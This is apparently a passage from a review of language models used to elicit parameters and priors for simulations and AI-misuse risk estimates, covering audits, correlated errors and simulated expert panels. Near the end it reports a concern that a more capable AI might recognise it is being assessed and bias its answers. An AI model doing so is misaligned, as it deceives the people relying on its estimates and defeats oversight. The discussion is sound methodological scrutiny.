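The result without examples matters most for $c$. Given only the names, the language models had a median $R^2$ of −0.34, worse than always predicting the average. They could use a few examples to find the right level, and the names to judge how the outcome varies around it. But a modeller who asks for $c$ usually has no examples from which the language model could find that level.

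*LLM-ACES* (2026) removes the names in a task closer to simulation, finding the equations that govern a changing system. Without the names, the equations Qwen3-32B proposed stopped improving at an error of about 0.0001. *LLM-ACES* attributes the added difficulty to the loss of memorised equations, but the names may also have helped the model apply ordinary physics.

### Descriptions on the wrong columns

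Removing names takes away all the descriptive information at once. Zou and Liu also kept that information for a set of New York house sales but attached it to the wrong columns. Suppose column 3 holds the floor area, but the prompt describes it as the building's age. A language model that uses the description will give column 3 the coefficient it previously gave to age, while one that ignores the description will leave column 3's coefficient unchanged.

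In all 20 rearrangements, the new answers correlated more strongly with the old answers when matched by description than when matched by column. If Flash-Lite had ignored the descriptions, the probability of this would have been about one in a million. The new answers were also wrong, as expected. A prior built from one set of them had a displacement of 1.09, compared with 0.45 for the original, and its predictions were 10% worse than those of a standard zero-centred prior.

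The columns in this test had neutral names. When Zou and Liu instead kept the real names and shuffled only the one-line descriptions, the answers hardly changed on 17 of 28 problems. Flash-Lite followed the descriptions where the names were meaningless, such as X1 to X8 in a dataset on building energy use. When a name and a description disagree, the model apparently tends to rely on the name.

This could be a problem for a parameter like $c$, because the important details are in the description. If a name like "isolation compliance rate" produces about the same figure whatever the prompt says about the disease or sick pay, wording the context carefully achieves little.

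Ma and colleagues swapped variable names in problems built from 25 known formulas. One formula describes how much a beam bends, which depends far more on the beam's depth than on its width. Depth and width were equal in every example, so only their names indicated which mattered more. Swapping the names moved the predictions in the expected direction in 92% of 2,500 comparisons and reversed the predicted relation in 69%. Without names, the language models' predictions favored neither variable.

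Ma and colleagues then added examples that contradicted the names. As these accumulated, the answers of four of the five language models moved towards the examples in a way consistent with Bayes' theorem. But they differed greatly in how much weight they gave to the names. On a scale from 0 (the names have no effect) to 1 (the examples have no effect), DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.04 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.81. If a modeller pastes a small local survey into the prompt for $c$, one language model's estimate may mostly repeat the survey, while another's may barely reflect it.

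### Sales and coefficients that were not in the training data

To rule out memorised data, Zou and Liu collected 1,434 sales of New York houses from 20 May to 30 June 2026. Flash-Lite's stated knowledge ends in January 2025, so its training data cannot have included these sales. The model gave priors for the effects of eight features on the price. Zou and Liu updated these priors with 20 sales and predicted the prices of other houses. The prediction error was 5.8% lower than with the best of several standard priors centred on zero.

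The advantage fell to 3.4% with 35 sales and 2.2% with 50, and disappeared with 100. Even with 20 sales, the advantage came from unusual houses. For houses similar to those in the sample, the elicited prior and the best classical prior did about equally well. The coefficient estimates improved more clearly, with 25% lower error.

This test excludes memorised sales but not memorised relationships. Larger houses cost more in 2026 for the same reasons as in 2016, and a language model can apply a coefficient from an older study in its training data. For practical purposes, that coefficient is still information about the domain. If sick pay raised isolation in past epidemics, it will probably do so in the next one. But the test provides little evidence about relationships that have changed since the training data ended.

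The problem about the pressure drop in a pipe also rules out the explanation that the model remembered the coefficients. The other two problems of this kind concerned the speed at which particles sink in a fluid and the costs of a firm. The prompts gave the range of each input but no formula. Flash-Lite got the sign of every relevant input right and gave every irrelevant input a coefficient of exactly zero. Its answers correlated at 0.93 to 0.99 with the true coefficients.

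The magnitudes can be wrong despite such a high correlation, because doubling or halving all the answers would not change it. The answers were only 35% to 54% closer to the best-fitting coefficients than an answer of zero for every input would have been. A physics textbook is enough to give the signs of the coefficients, since particles sink faster if they are larger and more slowly if the fluid is thicker. The size of each coefficient also depends on how much the inputs vary, so Flash-Lite had to combine the formula with the ranges in the prompt, which it did poorly. With 20 data points, its priors still beat the best classical prior on two of the problems, by 5.4% and 7.2%, and tied on the third, but this advantage was gone with 50 data points.

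These problems provide the audit's best evidence of derivation, since there was nothing to recall except the formula.

### A good answer to a different question

Some of the errors in the audit come from knowledge of a different quantity from the one requested. The requested coefficients were for a regression with several features, so each should express a feature's effect with the others held fixed. The answers mostly followed each feature's effect without adjustment for the others.

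For two features with correlation $\rho$ and coefficients $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, the effect of the first feature alone is

$$b_1 = \beta_1 + \rho\,\beta_2$$

Suppose floor area has a coefficient of 0.8 and the number of bedrooms has a coefficient of −0.2, because more bedrooms in the same floor area mean smaller rooms. If the two features have a correlation of 0.7, a regression on bedrooms alone gives a coefficient of $-0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.36$. Houses with more bedrooms do cost more, since they are usually larger, but a modeller who uses 0.36 in place of −0.2 has the wrong sign for the effect of adding bedrooms at a fixed floor area.

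On the diabetes data, the language models' answers correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with the effects of each feature alone, but only at 0.44 to 0.61 with the coefficients Zou and Liu had asked for. On a version of the California housing data, confusing the two accounted for 97% of Flash-Lite's squared displacement. Zou and Liu claim this explanation only for California, because the corresponding estimate for diabetes was unstable.

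Better instructions barely helped. When Zou and Liu told Flash-Lite to hold the other features fixed and gave it all the correlations between them, the share for California fell only from 98% to 96%. Converting the answers with the formula for correlated features made predictions worse on every benchmark they tried, probably because the conversion magnifies small errors when features are strongly correlated.

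An agent-based simulation can have the same problem if each agent's probability of isolating depends on several attributes. People with sick pay tend to earn more, and both sick pay and higher income may make it easier to stay at home. If a modeller elicits the two effects separately, each estimate may include part of the other effect, and that part would be counted twice in the simulation. Extending sick pay would then look more effective than it is.

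### Errors that language models share

If every language model mixes up the same two quantities, asking several models does not correct the error. Zou and Liu report that the errors of different answers had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99, whether the answers came from repeated draws, reworded prompts or different vendors. The exception was Claude and Flash-Lite, where the lowest correlation was 0.89. Combining 60 answers to 20 reworded prompts reduced the displacement by at most 9%.

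The answers were also very coarse. The 306 coefficients took only 28 different values, and 98% of the coefficients were multiples of 0.05. The language models seem to return typical textbook magnitudes instead of estimates for the case at hand. The correlations hardly changed when Zou and Liu added small random amounts to the answers, so rounding does not explain them.

Much of the agreement between language models on the California data came from the confusion between the two kinds of effect. After Zou and Liu removed that component, the pairwise correlations fell from 0.96–0.99 to 0.09–0.78. For the randomly generated coefficients, the correlations stayed at 0.96 or higher after the same correction.

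A high correlation of this kind can arise even when the language models share no false belief. If two models answer zero to every question, their errors are identical, because each error is the true value with its sign reversed. Either way, the modeller gains almost nothing from the second model's answer.

Zou and Liu compared Claude only with two of Google's Flash models, so they did not compare two leading language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on multiple-choice tests, errors correlate more strongly between individually accurate models and between models from the same developer. This suggests that stronger models would not be more independent.

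In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the language models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), diverse groups of models gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, but only by 0.2 to 4.3 per 100 questions.

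### Where the priors helped and where they hurt

The table shows how the elicited priors changed prediction error in the audit's main tests, each with 20 data points. The baseline is the best classical prior, except for breast cancer, where it is a standard prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Data | Language model | Change in error |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | Claude Opus 4.7 | −11.5% |
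| New York houses, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −5.8% |
| California houses, simulated prices | Claude Opus 4.7 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes | Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.8% |
| Random coefficients | Claude Opus 4.7 | +15.1% |
| Breast cancer | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +15.9% |
| California houses, real prices | Claude Opus 4.7 | +25.1% |

The large loss on real California prices comes from a few extreme cases. On the other houses, Claude's prior had an error about 5% lower than that of the best classical method in the table. The breast cancer results are harder to dismiss. Flash-Lite's prior made predictions worse and Claude's made them better, even though Flash-Lite got eight of the ten signs right and Claude only seven. Flash-Lite's extra correct sign was outweighed by coefficients of the wrong size and standard deviations that were too small. Its coefficients were typically 4.6 of its own stated standard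 deviations from the measured values, compared with 2.0 for Claude's.

A method can look better than it is when tested on only a few datasets, so Zou and Liu wrote down a selection rule before they retrieved any further data. The rule and a later extension yielded 18 problems, all with Flash-Lite as the respondent. With 20 data points, the elicited centre clearly helped on six problems, lowering the error by 1.7% to 7.4%, made little difference on eight, and raised the error on four by 8.8% to 57%.

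Two of the four, including the one with the 57% increase, were synthetic datasets whose descriptions do not match the process that generated the numbers. The dataset with the 57% increase is described as being about pollen, but a language model's knowledge of pollen is useless if the numbers follow some other rule. An agent-based simulation can create a similar mismatch, because a parameter called "fear of infection" may have a role in the code that has little to do with what people mean by the phrase.

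### Priors inferred from behaviour

A language model's expectations can be inferred from its predictions as well as from its answers to direct questions. Zhu and Griffiths did this with GPT-4, using a method that psychologists had developed for people. In one task, they gave GPT-4 the current age of a randomly chosen man and asked it to predict how long he would live. A program then picked a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, and GPT-4 made a new prediction from this age alone.

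A chain might begin with a man aged 104, for whom GPT-4 predicts a lifespan of 107. The program picks 38 from the range 1 to 107, and GPT-4 predicts 79. The next age is 12, and the prediction is 75. The unusual starting age soon stops mattering, because each new age contains little information about the previous prediction and GPT-4 supplies the rest.

To see why the chain ends at the prior, let $h$ be the lifespan and $d$ the age, and suppose GPT-4 responds with a random draw from its posterior $p(h \mid d)$. If the current lifespans already follow the prior $p(h)$, then the next ones, $h'$, follow

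$$\int p(h' \mid d)\left[\int p(d \mid h)\,p(h)\,dh\right]dd \;=\; \int p(h' \mid d)\,p(d)\,dd \;=\; p(h')$$

If a chain's first value is drawn from the prior, its later values therefore follow the prior too. Under general conditions, a chain that starts elsewhere approaches the same distribution. Zhu and Griffiths ran 100 chains of 12 steps for each quantity. The chains for lifespans settled after about two steps.

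The method can show that a language model does more than repeat people's default answers. People overestimate how long Egyptian pharaohs reigned, apparently because they have modern lifespans in mind, whereas GPT-4's chains settled on shorter, more realistic reigns. But settling is not by itself evidence of knowledge. The chains for when a Mars colony will be founded also settled, with a median of 2050, although this has not happened yet.

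The derivation also assumes that GPT-4 responds as a Bayesian would, which Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge is the key assumption. Their coin experiment shows why it matters. GPT-4 was given the results of ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another hundred. The program then used this prediction to generate the next ten flips. After 12 steps, most of the estimated proportions of heads were close to 0 or 1. This could reflect a real expectation that coins in such questions are heavily biased.

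But the estimates would also pile up at 0 and 1 if GPT-4 had no prior and simply repeated the share of heads it was shown. Sooner or later, ten flips would come up all heads or all tails, GPT-4 would predict 100 or 0 heads out of 100, and the chain could never leave that value. A modeller could run the same kind of chain for $c$, with ten infected people in place of ten flips, but would have to rule out this explanation before calling the result a prior.

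Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave a language model strings of letters and asked it to name the shift in a shift cipher. Such a cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. The strings were random and hid no message, so they gave no evidence for any of the 26 equally plausible shifts, and any preference had to come from the language model.

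They did not ask for an answer but read off the probability that the language model gave to each shift. Let $y_i$ be the vector of log-probabilities for string $i$, relative to one reference shift. They assume that

$$y_i = u + \delta_i + \eta_i$$

where $u$ is the preference common to all strings, $\delta_i$ is the evidence in string $i$ and $\eta_i$ is noise. With random strings $\delta_i$ is zero, so the estimate of $u$ is close to a plain average of the $y_i$. Converting it back to probabilities gives the default answer as a full distribution.

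All three language models tested had clear but different preferences among shifts. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a single shift, perhaps because Caesar's cipher used a shift of 3. Llama 3.2 3B spread its probability more widely and gave more weight to large shifts. These preferences may have little to do with ciphers, since a language model might favour certain numbers in any task. The three are also small open models, and companies that sell access to large models may not provide the probabilities that the method requires.

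Cheng and colleagues applied the same method to questions about people that the text does not answer, so "unknown" is the correct choice. Gemma 3 4B had similar scores for disability and religion on a standard measure of bias. For religion, however, the language model put most of its probability on "unknown", while for disability it put little there and split most of its probability between the stereotyped answer and the opposite one. The bias score did not show how often the language model was guessing, just as the centre of a prior does not show its width.

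### When bias and knowledge come from the same text

One objection to these experiments is that they don't separate domain knowledge from training bias, because a language model learns both survey results and stereotypes from text. On this view, "bias" may just mean knowledge that turns out to be wrong.

Domain knowledge and default answers both come from the language model, as the objection says, so the difference must be in what changes the answers. Suppose that 70% of infected people isolate in a country with generous sick pay and 30% in a country without it. A language model that answers 55% for both is giving a default. One that answers 65% and 45% understates the difference, but its answers contain information about the domain. But if those two answers swap when the countries' names are swapped and their sick pay is left the same, the answers depend on the names and not on sick pay.

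A response to domain words is therefore not enough to show domain knowledge. Akke and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 chose too many aromatic amino acids when the prompt contained the protein name "TrpB", although these gave worse results on average. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 also consistently avoided the best ligand in one of the chemical datasets. Both preferences look like expertise and would pass a test that only removes names, because the choices depend on the chemistry in the prompt. Showing that they are wrong requires comparing the choices with measured results.

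A language model's answer can also depend on the wrong feature of the domain. If the model had learned what people intend to do rather than what they do, it would give a higher $c$ where intentions are stronger, but the same $c$ if people's behaviour got worse while their intentions stayed the same.

To test $c$ directly, researchers would ask the language model for its value in many settings where actual isolation has been measured but the results are not yet published, then compare the differences between the answers with the differences between the measurements. None of the experiments above did this for a behavioural probability. The three problems with unpublished coefficients come closest.

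## Comparisons with human expert panels

For most behavioural parameters, nobody has measured the right answer, so researchers often compare a language model's estimates with those of human experts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) rely on such a comparison in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They want to estimate the harm that people could do by misusing AI, but there is little data on past harm, and few experts know both AI and the fields at risk. They therefore explore using language models as estimators, after checking them against human experts. Such a check can show that a language model agrees with the experts, but both could still be wrong.

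### Psychologists and simulated psychologists

*Had enough of experts?* (Selby, Iwashita and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with six psychology researchers. Angelika Stefan and colleagues had interviewed the six for a study published in 2022 and asked each for a prior on typical small-to-medium effects in their own specialism. The researchers gave their priors as histograms, some for Cohen's δ (the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations) and others for correlations.

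Selby and colleagues put similar questions to GPT-4 and to language models from the Llama and Mistral families. They told the language model to act as an expert, a conference of experts or someone with no relevant background, and some prompts also mentioned SHELF, the workshop protocol for human experts. Chatbots often avoid such questions by recommending a real expert, so the prompts required a distribution in a fixed format, such as Beta(1, 1).

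Most language models centred their priors for δ on 0.2 to 0.25, while GPT-4 centred its priors on about 0.5. Psychology textbooks call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one, so these centres may only reflect the phrase "small to medium" in the question. Asking the models to play experts in different branches of psychology made no noticeable difference, as one would also expect if they were giving a default answer.

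For correlations, the language models' priors had little in common with the human experts' priors. GPT-4 gave a symmetric distribution with a single peak. The other models gave a "bathtub" distribution, which puts most of its probability near the two ends of the range. Taken literally, the bathtub shape means that a typical correlation in psychology is either negligible or nearly perfect.

The widths also seemed to depend more on the language model than on the subject. Mistral 7B always gave δ a t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is close to normal, while a large Llama model used 5, which makes extreme values more likely. Some other models gave extreme values more probability when told to act as an expert or follow SHELF, although these instructions contain no information about psychology.

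In a second experiment on 25 proportions from fields such as healthcare and marketing, the GPT models consistently gave more confident priors than the Llama models. Mistral 7B occasionally gave a Beta prior whose first parameter was 1,000 or more, which is equivalent to observing over a thousand cases. Two language models with the same information about isolation could therefore return Beta(55, 45) and Beta(5.5, 4.5) for $c$, the share of infected people who isolate.

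A third experiment compared the priors with measured December weather in 25 cities. In many cases, a simple statistical model fitted to only two observations, the minimum it needs, predicted better than the elicited prior. The priors were slightly better for large cities. *Had Enough of Experts?*, a shorter workshop paper by Selby, Spriestersbach and colleagues, suggests that language models may default to data from well-studied regions. All of these language models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

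### Close on probabilities, far apart on counts

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, compared nine cybersecurity experts with five simulated ones on how much AI would help criminals attack small companies with ransomware. The researchers divided the risk into ten factors, including the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage. For every factor, the respondents considered five levels of AI capability, each defined by the hardest test task the AI could solve.

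Each human expert had to make fifty estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after an online discussion. Only nine of the 43 experts the researchers approached agreed to take part. The simulated experts were five personas played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They answered only once, because a second round had made little difference in early trials.

On probabilities, the language model's estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. On numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars, they were often lower, by up to 70%. The expected annual damage is roughly a product of these factors:

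$$\text{damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts} \times P(\text{success}) \times \text{loss per success}$$

If the language model's and the human experts' probabilities agree exactly, but the model's other three factors are each 55% lower, its product is about 11 times smaller. The experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were indeed sometimes more than ten times the model's.

Agreement on the probabilities is also less impressive than it looks. A probability can't exceed 1, which limits how far two estimates can differ. The respondents also received a baseline value for attackers without AI, and repeating it would have brought them close to the experts wherever the experts expected little change. Even a 15% gap, such as the one between 0.55 and 0.47, can matter. In the simulated town, it is the difference between no large outbreak and one that infects about a tenth of the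 population.

The five personas also varied less than the nine experts, which Murray and colleagues say could reflect genuine agreement or a lack of diversity. They checked whether respondents gave wider ranges when their best guess was further from the group's average, as someone who knows that others disagree perhaps should. The correlation between range width and this distance averaged 0.38 for the human experts, and the language model was less consistent.

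Some of the language model's estimates were incoherent. By the study's definition, an AI that can solve a harder task can also solve the easier ones, so the estimated risk should never fall as the tasks get harder, but for some factors it did. The estimates may have reflected how relevant each task seemed, or the ranking of the tasks may have been wrong. The human experts saw all the tasks together, which makes it easier to give a rising series of estimates, but their answers weren't entirely coherent either. One expert gave the same estimate for every task, and another gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

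Murray and colleagues then used the language model alone for eight other kinds of attack. In two of the scenarios, spying by states and ransomware against large companies, giving attackers current AI lowered the expected damage. One reason was that the language model expected AI tools to cause friction and mislead their users. Another was the width of its ranges. For counts and amounts, the study used a distribution whose mean depends on the lowest value $a$, the most likely value $m$ and the highest value $b$:

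$$\mu = \frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

Suppose the baseline for the number of attackers is most likely 10 but could be anything from 5 to 100, with a mean of about 24. If a language model raises the most likely value to 12 but gives a range of only 8 to 18, the mean falls to about 12. A simulation that draws from this prior will contain about half as many attackers on average, even though the most likely value is higher.

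*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) repeated the comparison for small companies, using GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. Fritz is an author of both studies. The table shows the median estimates of two factors for the most capable AI.

| Factor | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

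Multiplying the medians gives about 12,000 attempts per year for the human experts, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 158,000 for Opus. The rationales from both language models included the same kinds of limits on the number of attackers, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so they don't explain why one estimate is more than six times the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimates were mostly lower than the experts', so a modeller can't correct for the difference with a fixed multiplier.

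### Personas, rounds and a mediator

*Scalable Delphi* gives all the roles in a Delphi study to a language model. Each simulated expert receives the question, an evidence package and a persona, such as a malware engineer or a compliance officer, and answers with an estimate and reasons. A simulated mediator summarises the answers anonymously, and the experts revise them. In symbols, the estimate of expert $j$ in round $r$ is

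$$\hat p_j^{(r)} = \mathcal{M}\left(Q, E, \pi_j, F^{(r-1)}\right)$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the language model, $Q$ the question, $E$ the evidence, $\pi_j$ the persona and $F^{(r-1)}$ the feedback from the previous round. The panel's answer is the average of the final estimates. Only $\pi_j$ differs between the experts, so the diversity of the panel depends on how much a persona can change.

Assigning different expert personas to a language model changes its estimates rather little. In the ransomware study, estimates from different personas on the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points per task in the first round, while estimates from the same persona on different language models differed by 4.8. After feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between language models was still 4.4. In another study, replacing the specialists with five identical "superforecasters"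 changed the panel's estimates by only 3.0 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus.

Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and by the disagreement between language models, not by the spread of the final answers.

Feedback can also remove a correct answer. The information sheet for the ransomware study stated that 30% of victims pay and that these victims pay \$550,000. The researchers wanted the average payment among victims who pay, and the human experts understood this. But the wording could also mean the average over all victims, which is $0.30 \times 550{,}000 = 165{,}000$ dollars. Four of the five simulated experts in each panel started from the lower figure.

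The mediator then told the Opus panel that one estimate was notably higher than the rest. The expert who gave it had read the question as intended, but cut its estimate for the least capable AI from \$575,000 to \$275,000 because it was an outlier. The corresponding expert on the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and pointed out that the others were probably mixing the size of a payment with its probability. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified the wording, every first-round estimate for that level was within 6% of \$550,000.

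The mistake appeared only in the longer reasoning that the language model produced before answering, not in the Opus panel's written reasons. The same thing could happen with $c$, because "the probability that an infected person isolates" also has several readings. A simulated panel could use the wrong one and still give sensible reasons for its number.

### Testing estimates of quantities that nobody can observe

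No one can observe the probability that a new kind of attack will succeed, so an estimate of it cannot be scored against a true value. Lorenz and Fritz therefore look for conditions that any good estimator must meet. It must do well on similar quantities that can be measured. Relevant evidence should also move its estimates in the right direction, and removing evidence should make them worse.

An estimator that fails either test is unreliable, but one that passes may still be wrong about the quantity of interest. How much a pass is worth depends on how easily a bad estimator could achieve it. In terms of odds,

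$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

If bad estimators pass as often as good ones, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the test has told us nothing.

For the first condition, Lorenz and Fritz used three cybersecurity benchmarks, sets of tasks on which other researchers had already measured the success rates of AI agents. They hid one success rate at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others and from descriptions of the agents. The estimates of GPT-5.1 and Opus correlated with the measured rates at 0.91 to 0.98 (0.87 to 0.95 in the paper's first version, from February 2026). On the Cybench benchmark, the average error was under five percentage points.

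Some of the simple rules used for comparison were too easy to beat. On Cybench and on CyberGym, the rule was to predict the average of the other agents. For an agent with success rate $x_i$ among $n$ agents, this average is

$$\frac{\sum_j x_j - x_i}{n-1}$$

which falls as $x_i$ rises, so its correlation with the true rates is always exactly −1. On the third benchmark, BountyBench, the agents had three types of task, and the average for each type already had a correlation of 0.79. Much of the high correlation there reflects the fact that the agents were far better at repairing a known flaw than at finding one.

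The second condition gives stronger support. When the researchers hid the names and descriptions of the agents and the benchmark in the first version's tests, the correlation on Cybench fell from above 0.85 to around zero or below. On CyberGym it fell from above 0.94 to between 0.5 and 0.7. On BountyBench it was still about 0.82, because the table of numbers shows how task types differ even without names.

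Memory of published results doesn't explain the language models' accuracy on Cybench. When asked for the agents' success rates without being given any of the other scores, GPT-5.1 was off by 18.9 percentage points on average and Opus by 13.4. The models seem to have combined the scores in the prompt with what they knew about the agents, both of which are information about the domain.

The language models' uncertainty estimates were much less reliable than their best guesses. The ranges they gave as plausible contained the measured rate in only 39% to 80% of cases. In the first version of the paper, the first condition included coverage, which requires stated intervals to contain the truth about as often as they should. The ranges fail that condition even though the best guesses meet it, and a prior needs both to be reliable.

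The benchmark test is also easier than the task most modellers face. An equivalent test for the town would give the language model descriptions and measured isolation rates for fifteen other towns, then ask it to estimate the rate in the sixteenth. A modeller with such data would already have a fairly good prior.

### What agreement with experts is worth

Lorenz and Fritz argue that agreement with human experts suggests the estimates follow real features of the domain and are not just products of the language model or the procedure. Their most striking example comes from an earlier study by Murray's group, in which two human panels estimated how likely attackers with AI help were to succeed at developing malware. The two panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, while GPT-5.1 differed from the first panel by only 5.0.

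The two human panels differ by 16.6 points on average, so if GPT-5.1 is 5.0 points from the first panel, it must be at least 11.6 points from the second. Opus differed from the first panel by 12.8 points. Because the panels are so far apart, at least one of them must be wrong by 8.3 points or more on average. Nobody knows which one, so the comparison can't show whether GPT-5.1 agreed with the more accurate panel.

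Shared sources are a more general problem. Let $\theta$ be the true value, $s$ the error that the experts and the language model have in common, and $u_H$ and $u_L$ the errors that belong to the humans and the language model alone. The difference between their estimates is

$$(\theta + s + u_H) - (\theta + s + u_L) = u_H - u_L$$

Any error that the experts and the language model share cancels when their estimates are compared, so even perfect agreement doesn't show how large that error is. For example, if both have relied on surveys of people's intentions, they may agree on a $c$ of around 0.6 although the true share is 0.35. Different language models share most of their error in some tests, and experts who learned from the same literature could share part of it too.

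A language model's agreement with a panel is weaker evidence that the model estimates well if both have drawn on the same sources. Suppose a good estimator agrees with the panel 80% of the time, and we initially give the model a 50% chance of being a good one. If a bad estimator would agree only 20% of the time, the odds formula raises that chance to 80% when the model agrees. If shared sources make a bad estimator agree 60% of the time, the chance rises only to 57%.

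The experts may also be wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most experts did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. A language model that reproduced the experts' forecast would have looked well validated despite being wrong by at least five years.

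Disagreement is hard to interpret for the same reason. The third study that Lorenz and Fritz replicated used Cooke's classical model to ask 22 specialists how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. For 2050 with strong warming, both language models gave a median of about 65 mm, compared with 120 mm for the human panel. For 2300, GPT-5.1 was still at about half the human figure, while Opus was close to it. The 2019 human study could have been in the training data, but the language models apparently didn't just repeat its results. However, the sea level in 2300 is unknown, and the human panel may be further off than the language models.

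Sometimes, though, a modeller can find the cause of a disagreement. In the malware study, the language models' estimates of the attackers' chance of success were 51% to 61% for an AI able to solve a task called "Unbreakable", while the human panels' estimates were 30% to 39%. The human experts had noticed that the official measure of difficulty, the fastest human team's time, overstated how hard this task was. The language models' estimates may have relied on that measure without correcting for this. Here, as with the ransom payments, the comparison is useful because it shows a modeller where to look for a mistake, although agreement between estimates doesn't prove that they are correct.

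### Cost, reruns and legitimacy

Simulated panels are cheap and fast. Repeating the malware study with GPT-5.1 cost \$1.69 and took five minutes, and the fifty ransomware estimates cost \$10.94 and took eleven minutes. A human Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months. When the alternative is an undocumented guess, a simulated panel at least leaves a record of the question, the evidence and the answers.

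A modeller can delete a fact from a language model's prompt and ask for the estimate again, whereas human experts can't forget a fact after they have used it. If the estimate of $c$ stays the same without the paragraph on sick pay, that paragraph had no influence on the estimate, however often the model's written reasons mention sick pay.

Reruns can also incorporate new evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz added ice-sheet measurements from after 2018 to the prompt, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%. The median for 2300 with strong warming fell from 1,178 to 941 mm. The measurements covered only a few years and were close to the existing trend, so it is unclear whether they justify lowering a forecast for 2300 by a fifth. Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that the size of the change is right. A rerun shows that the estimate changes with new evidence, but judging whether it changes by the right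 amount requires a separate standard.

Specialists disagree about how far to trust panels of simulated experts. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Some participants worried that simulated experts are new and lack empirical validation. There was also a strong desire to find out whether simulated experts could replace human panels, because few people understand both AI and a specific risk, and their time is expensive.

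Jackson and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the ransomware study, say the estimates reflect the training data and are open to bias and manipulation. They note that human panels disagree with each other, which makes the human baseline uncertain too. They also see a circularity in asking AI systems to estimate the risks of AI. A more capable system might recognise that it is being used for an assessment and bias its answers. This concern is weaker for an epidemic, because the language model isn't estimating the effects of systems like itself.

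Legitimacy is a separate problem. Jackson and colleagues expect policymakers to be more sceptical of a language model than of human experts, even where the language model forecasts equally well or better. They recommend using a structured process, as with human experts, and combining automated estimates with human oversight. In the ransomware study, one cybersecurity expert provided this oversight by reviewing all the language model's estimates of AI's effects for implausible values. Such a review can catch an absurd estimate of the number of attackers, but a ransom estimate of \$165,000 looks plausible unless the reviewer also checks which question the language model was answering.

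## What happens inside simulations

Experts and language models may share an error, so comparing their estimates can miss it. The most direct test of an elicited prior would be to put it into an agent-based simulation and compare the output with real outcomes, such as hospital admissions or share prices. Hardly anyone has published such a test. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) describes a similar gap in research on simulated behaviour, where most studies compare language models with laboratory experiments or check only whether the behaviour looks plausible.

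Most available studies examine agents' decisions during the run, which are only indirect evidence about elicited priors. But the same assumption about how people behave could produce both a simulated person who quarantines too readily and a prior for $c$ that is too high.

### Elicited numbers as fixed parameters

In *LLM-Assisted Behavioural and Scenario Augmentation for Agent-Based Energy Adoption Models*, a language model supplied numbers for a simulation of Irish dairy farms that may install solar panels. An existing simulation already gave each farm a probability of installing them, $p_{\text{base}}$, based on the expected profit. The language model drafted three sets of weights for five influences, such as grants and electricity prices, together with a sensitivity $s$ for each set. The researchers reviewed the numbers and fixed them before the run. If $B$ is the weighted score of a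 farm's conditions, from 0 to 100 with 50 as neutral, the new probability is

$$p = p_{\text{base}}\left(1 + s\,\frac{B-50}{50}\right)$$

within set limits. The sensitivity is 0.25 in the "conservative" set, 0.50 in the "balanced" set and 0.70 in the "optimistic" set. A score of 60 therefore raises a farm's probability by 5%, 10% or 14%.

By 2040, the conservative numbers led to about 4.7% more installations than the original simulation, the balanced ones to 6.2–6.5% more and the optimistic ones to 11.2–12.8% more. The formula produces this order almost automatically when conditions are better than neutral, but the study counts it as a sign of robustness. The other checks were that the multipliers stayed within their limits, the ranking of scenarios was stable and results did not vary too much between random seeds. Invented sensitivities could pass all these checks because none uses data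 on what farmers do.

*Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters* (Yee and Koh, 2026) compares a simulation's output with data. Yee and Koh gave four language models made-up investment problems and calculated behavioural parameters from the answers. One parameter is loss aversion, where a value of 2.25 means that someone needs a possible gain of \$225 to accept an equal chance of losing \$100. Another is extrapolation, $\theta$, the weight a forecast gives to the latest change. Every prompt also described the type of investor the language model should be.

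| Parameter | "Rational" investor | Investor with the bias | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 1.12 | 3.00 | 2.25 |
| Herding (share who follow the crowd) | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
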